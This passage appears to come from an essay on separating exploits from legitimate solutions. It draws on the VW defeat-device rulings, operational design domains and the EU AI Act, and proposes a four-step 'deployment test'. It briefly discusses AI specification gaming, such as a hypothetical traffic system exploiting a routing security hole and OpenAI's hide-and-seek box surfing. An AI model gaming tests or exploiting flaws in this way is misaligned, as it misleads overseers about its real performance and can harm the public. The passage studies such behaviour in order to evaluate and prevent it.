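The EU's emissions regulation allows a defeat device that protects the engine and keeps the car safe to drive, but the EU's top court interpreted this exception narrowly. The device must prevent an immediate risk of engine damage or accident that would make driving dangerous, and it qualifies only if no other technique was available when the authorities approved it. Preventing gradual clogging or ageing doesn't qualify. Even a device that meets these conditions is illegal if it operates for most of the year in normal driving. *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (Insurance Journal, 2022) reports that Volkswagen nevertheless said the ruling confirmed that its software was legal. The article puts the cost of the whole emissions scandal at more than 32 billion euros by then.

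The Court held that a car with a prohibited defeat device lacks the quality a consumer can reasonably expect, even if its approval certificate is valid. Agence Europe's *EU law protects special interests of purchaser of a motor vehicle* reports a later ruling that buyers of such cars have a right to compensation.

### A deployment test in four steps

These practices suggest an alternative to the sim-to-real test, which one could call the *deployment test*:

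1. **Describe.** Before looking at the solution, write down the conditions in which the system should work, the outcome it should produce and anything it must not rely on.
2. **Sample.** Run the system in a selection of those conditions, including rare and extreme ones.
3. **Measure.** Check the outcome with an instrument or a person whose readings played no part in training.
4. **Classify.** Compare the results with the description and find out what the system's success depends on.

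For the Caddy, the description would cover the temperatures and altitudes usual in the EU. Testers would drive the car at, say, −5, 5, 15 and 25 °C, and on a mountain road. They would measure the exhaust at the tailpipe, without relying on the engine's software. They would find high emissions in the cold and trace them to the software's use of the temperature reading.

Testers need to sample carefully because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a delivery robot completes 99 per cent of its trips in dry weather, 95 per cent in rain and 20 per cent in snow. If 70 per cent of its trips are in dry weather, 25 per cent in rain and 5 per cent in snow, its overall success rate is 94 per cent, even though it usually fails in snow. A random sample of 20 trips also has more than a one-in-three chance of including no snow at all. Testers should therefore choose some trips in each kind of weather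 and report the results separately. Thompson's plan to score circuits on ten chips at different temperatures and voltages followed the same reasoning.

The last step requires judgement, because a difference in results can have several causes.

| Training or official test | Described conditions | Why | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | It relies only on things the description allows | Legitimate | A car steers by lane paint on well-marked motorways |
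| Works | Works | It relies on something the description rules out | Exploit | A traffic system uses a security hole |
| Works | Fails | It relies on a feature of the test that nobody meant it to use | Exploit | The Caddy cleans its exhaust fully only in mild weather |
| Works | Fails | The designers set up the test wrongly | Ordinary failure | A robot trained with a heavy bin knocks over a light one |
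| Fails | Works | The test leaves something out | Legitimate | An evolved circuit works on its chip but not in simulation |

Much of the sim-to-real test still applies to robots, because most of the samples will be physical trials. A description of a robot's operating conditions should specify the floor, the temperature range and the kind of bin, but one for a program or a proof need not mention anything physical.

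### Conditions that nobody listed

A description of conditions will always leave something out. ISO concedes that no practical operational design domain (ODD) covers everything that can happen where a vehicle will operate. Thompson listed seven factors that could affect his circuit. Layzell's oscillators depended on a soldering iron on the next bench, which was not one of the seven and which few people would have thought of.

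Descriptions are still necessary, because every hardware trial also takes place in particular conditions, and without a description there is no record of which ones mattered. ISO's rule about broad terms offers some protection against omissions, since a manufacturer who writes "rain" and forgets about cloudbursts is still responsible for cloudbursts. The phrase "normal use" works similarly, because a court can apply it to circumstances that the legislators never listed.

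Engineers can also give a system a fallback, such as stopping safely, for conditions outside those it was designed for. This works only if the system can detect those conditions. A car that misclassifies an unfamiliar kind of glare as open road will not detect that it has left its ODD. The objection therefore has some force, and a solution that passes the deployment test has passed only for the conditions somebody thought to include.

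### Conditions that change after release

A system can make even a good description out of date. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) mentions the Californian town of Los Gatos, where routing software directed drivers to a short cut that couldn't handle so many cars, congesting suburban roads. The short cut would have worked well in a test with only a few cars.

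Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers keep a *Reward Report* recording what a system optimises, what its designers assume about its effects and how both change over time. They argue that reissuing a description of the model is not enough, because it leaves out why the designers chose particular learning algorithms, what they expect those algorithms to do and what evidence would count against those assumptions. For the routing software, one such assumption would be that a road stays quick after the software recommends it.

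The AI Act likewise requires providers to use data from a system's operation after release when assessing its risks. A provider may also have to reassess a system after a *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. That definition covers only changes to the system, so providers have to detect changes in its surroundings through monitoring.

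The deployment test can account for changing conditions if testers date their verdicts and repeat the test after each change. A later failure does not turn an earlier solution into an exploit. In the hypothetical warehouse, a robot that slid along padded walls with the manager's approval was working legitimately until somebody removed the padding, after which it needed a new policy.

### Flaws that are still there in deployment

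A system can exploit a flaw in its deployment environment. In a hypothetical example from Krakovna and colleagues, a traffic system finds a security hole in the real routing infrastructure where it will operate. Sampling more cities with the same software won't expose the exploit, because they all have the security hole.

An independent measurement helps when the flaw affects only the score. If the traffic system has altered its own speed readings, roadside counters will show that the traffic is no faster. But if it uses the security hole to turn every light green for its own vehicles, those vehicles really will travel faster, and an accurate measurement will confirm it.

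This objection rules out any version of the deployment test that treats success under deployment conditions as sufficient. That version would repeat the mistake of the intent claim, with a more precise environment in place of "reality". The description therefore has to separate the conditions a system must cope with from those it may rely on. For example, a traffic system should keep working if the infrastructure has security holes, but it should not exploit those holes.

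Under the law on defeat devices, cold air is a normal condition that every car has to cope with. A car may measure the temperature, but it may not use that measurement to weaken its emission controls, except for a few narrow purposes such as preventing immediate danger. The prohibition covers any parameter that software might sense, so legislators did not have to predict that Volkswagen would choose temperature and altitude.

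Few designers can rule out every objectionable method in advance. When a system succeeds by a method that the description neither allows nor forbids, someone has to decide afterwards whether the method is acceptable. The deployment test provides evidence about how the method works, but it doesn't settle that decision.

### Does the description assume the answer?

Designers already express what they want when they describe the conditions, the outcome and what a system may rely on, so one could object that the deployment test merely reflects their opinion.

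Whether a behavior counts as an exploit depends largely on what the designer intended, and it should, because no test can identify an exploit without that information. The sim-to-real test needs it too, but treating a laboratory robot as neutral hides that need. A written description of the designer's intentions lets other people read and dispute them.

The more serious danger is that designers will adjust the description to suit the solution. The University of York advises narrowing the operating conditions if a vehicle can't be shown to be safe. This is sensible before release, provided the vehicle then stays within the narrower conditions. If a company narrowed them after an accident and concluded that its car had never failed, that would be an excuse. Writing the description before the test makes this harder, as does the AI Act's requirement that providers define their measures in advance.

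Designers also can't be the only people who decide which conditions count. The seller of the Caddy proposed a clear description, the conditions of the approval test, and the car was acceptable under those conditions. The Court rejected that description because the regulation had a different purpose. Under the AI Act, a provider's advertising is part of the evidence for the intended purpose, so a company that advertises a system as suitable for every hospital can't later defend it by pointing to instructions that mention only one.

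### Solutions that work in only one place

Engineers usually distrust a solution that depends on the quirks of one site. Under the deployment test, this distrust is justified if a robot will work in many buildings, because a policy that depends on one building's uneven floor will fail in most of them. The distrust is misplaced if the robot will only ever work in that building, because the floor is then part of its deployment conditions.

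Suppose a hospital has a delivery robot that finds its position by detecting the bump at each expansion joint in the corridor. No simulator included the joints, and the robot gets lost in the manufacturer's laboratory. In the hospital it is more accurate than robots that use cameras, because the lighting is poor and the joints don't move. The hospital has no reason to reject this navigation method merely because it fails elsewhere. Automated driving standards also accept systems for a single area, and under ISO's rules an operational design domain that names a zone includes everything inside it that isn't explicitly excluded.

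Three things could still count against the robot. The hospital may replace the floor, so the description should record that the robot needs the joints, and maintenance staff should know this. The hospital may sell the robot or move it to another wing, which would make the claim that it would "only ever" work there false. And the quirk may be one the robot should not use in any building. For example, it should not save time by pushing through a fire door with a broken latch, even if the latch is broken only in this hospital.

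### Harm outside the stated conditions

The stakes claim, that reality matters most because the consequences occur there, shows a limit of the deployment test. A car that hits a pedestrian does as much harm outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, as inside it. If only crashes inside the ODD counted, a manufacturer could improve a car's safety record by narrowing the ODD.

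Some of the people a product puts at risk may never use it. Nitrogen oxides from the Caddy affected anyone who breathed the air near the road. The seller and the German government asked the Court to weigh environmental interests against manufacturers' economic interests. The Court answered that the legislators had already considered those costs when they set the limits, and that expensive research or more frequent maintenance could not justify a defeat device.

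The AI Act also covers more than intended use. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse, and the definition of a *serious incident* does not mention the intended purpose. It includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, whether the system causes them directly or indirectly. The 2026 amendment prohibits the sale of AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also prohibits systems that nobody intended for this, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

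Rare departures from the stated conditions can add up. Suppose a delivery vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD) on one trip in 1,000, and one in 100 of those trips causes a serious injury. Testers who sample only the ODD will see none of these injuries, but a fleet that makes two million trips a year will cause about 20 of them. ISO's advice to test outside the ODD therefore matters, even though a vehicle there needs only to stop safely or refuse to start, not complete its journey.

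Whether a solution is an exploit and whether it is safe enough to release are separate questions. The box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game was an exploit that hurt nobody. A delivery vehicle can do what its designers intended, pass every test in its operational design domain and still injure too many people when it leaves that domain. The conditions relevant to safety are all those in which the system could plausibly cause harm, including ones its designers would prefer to leave out.
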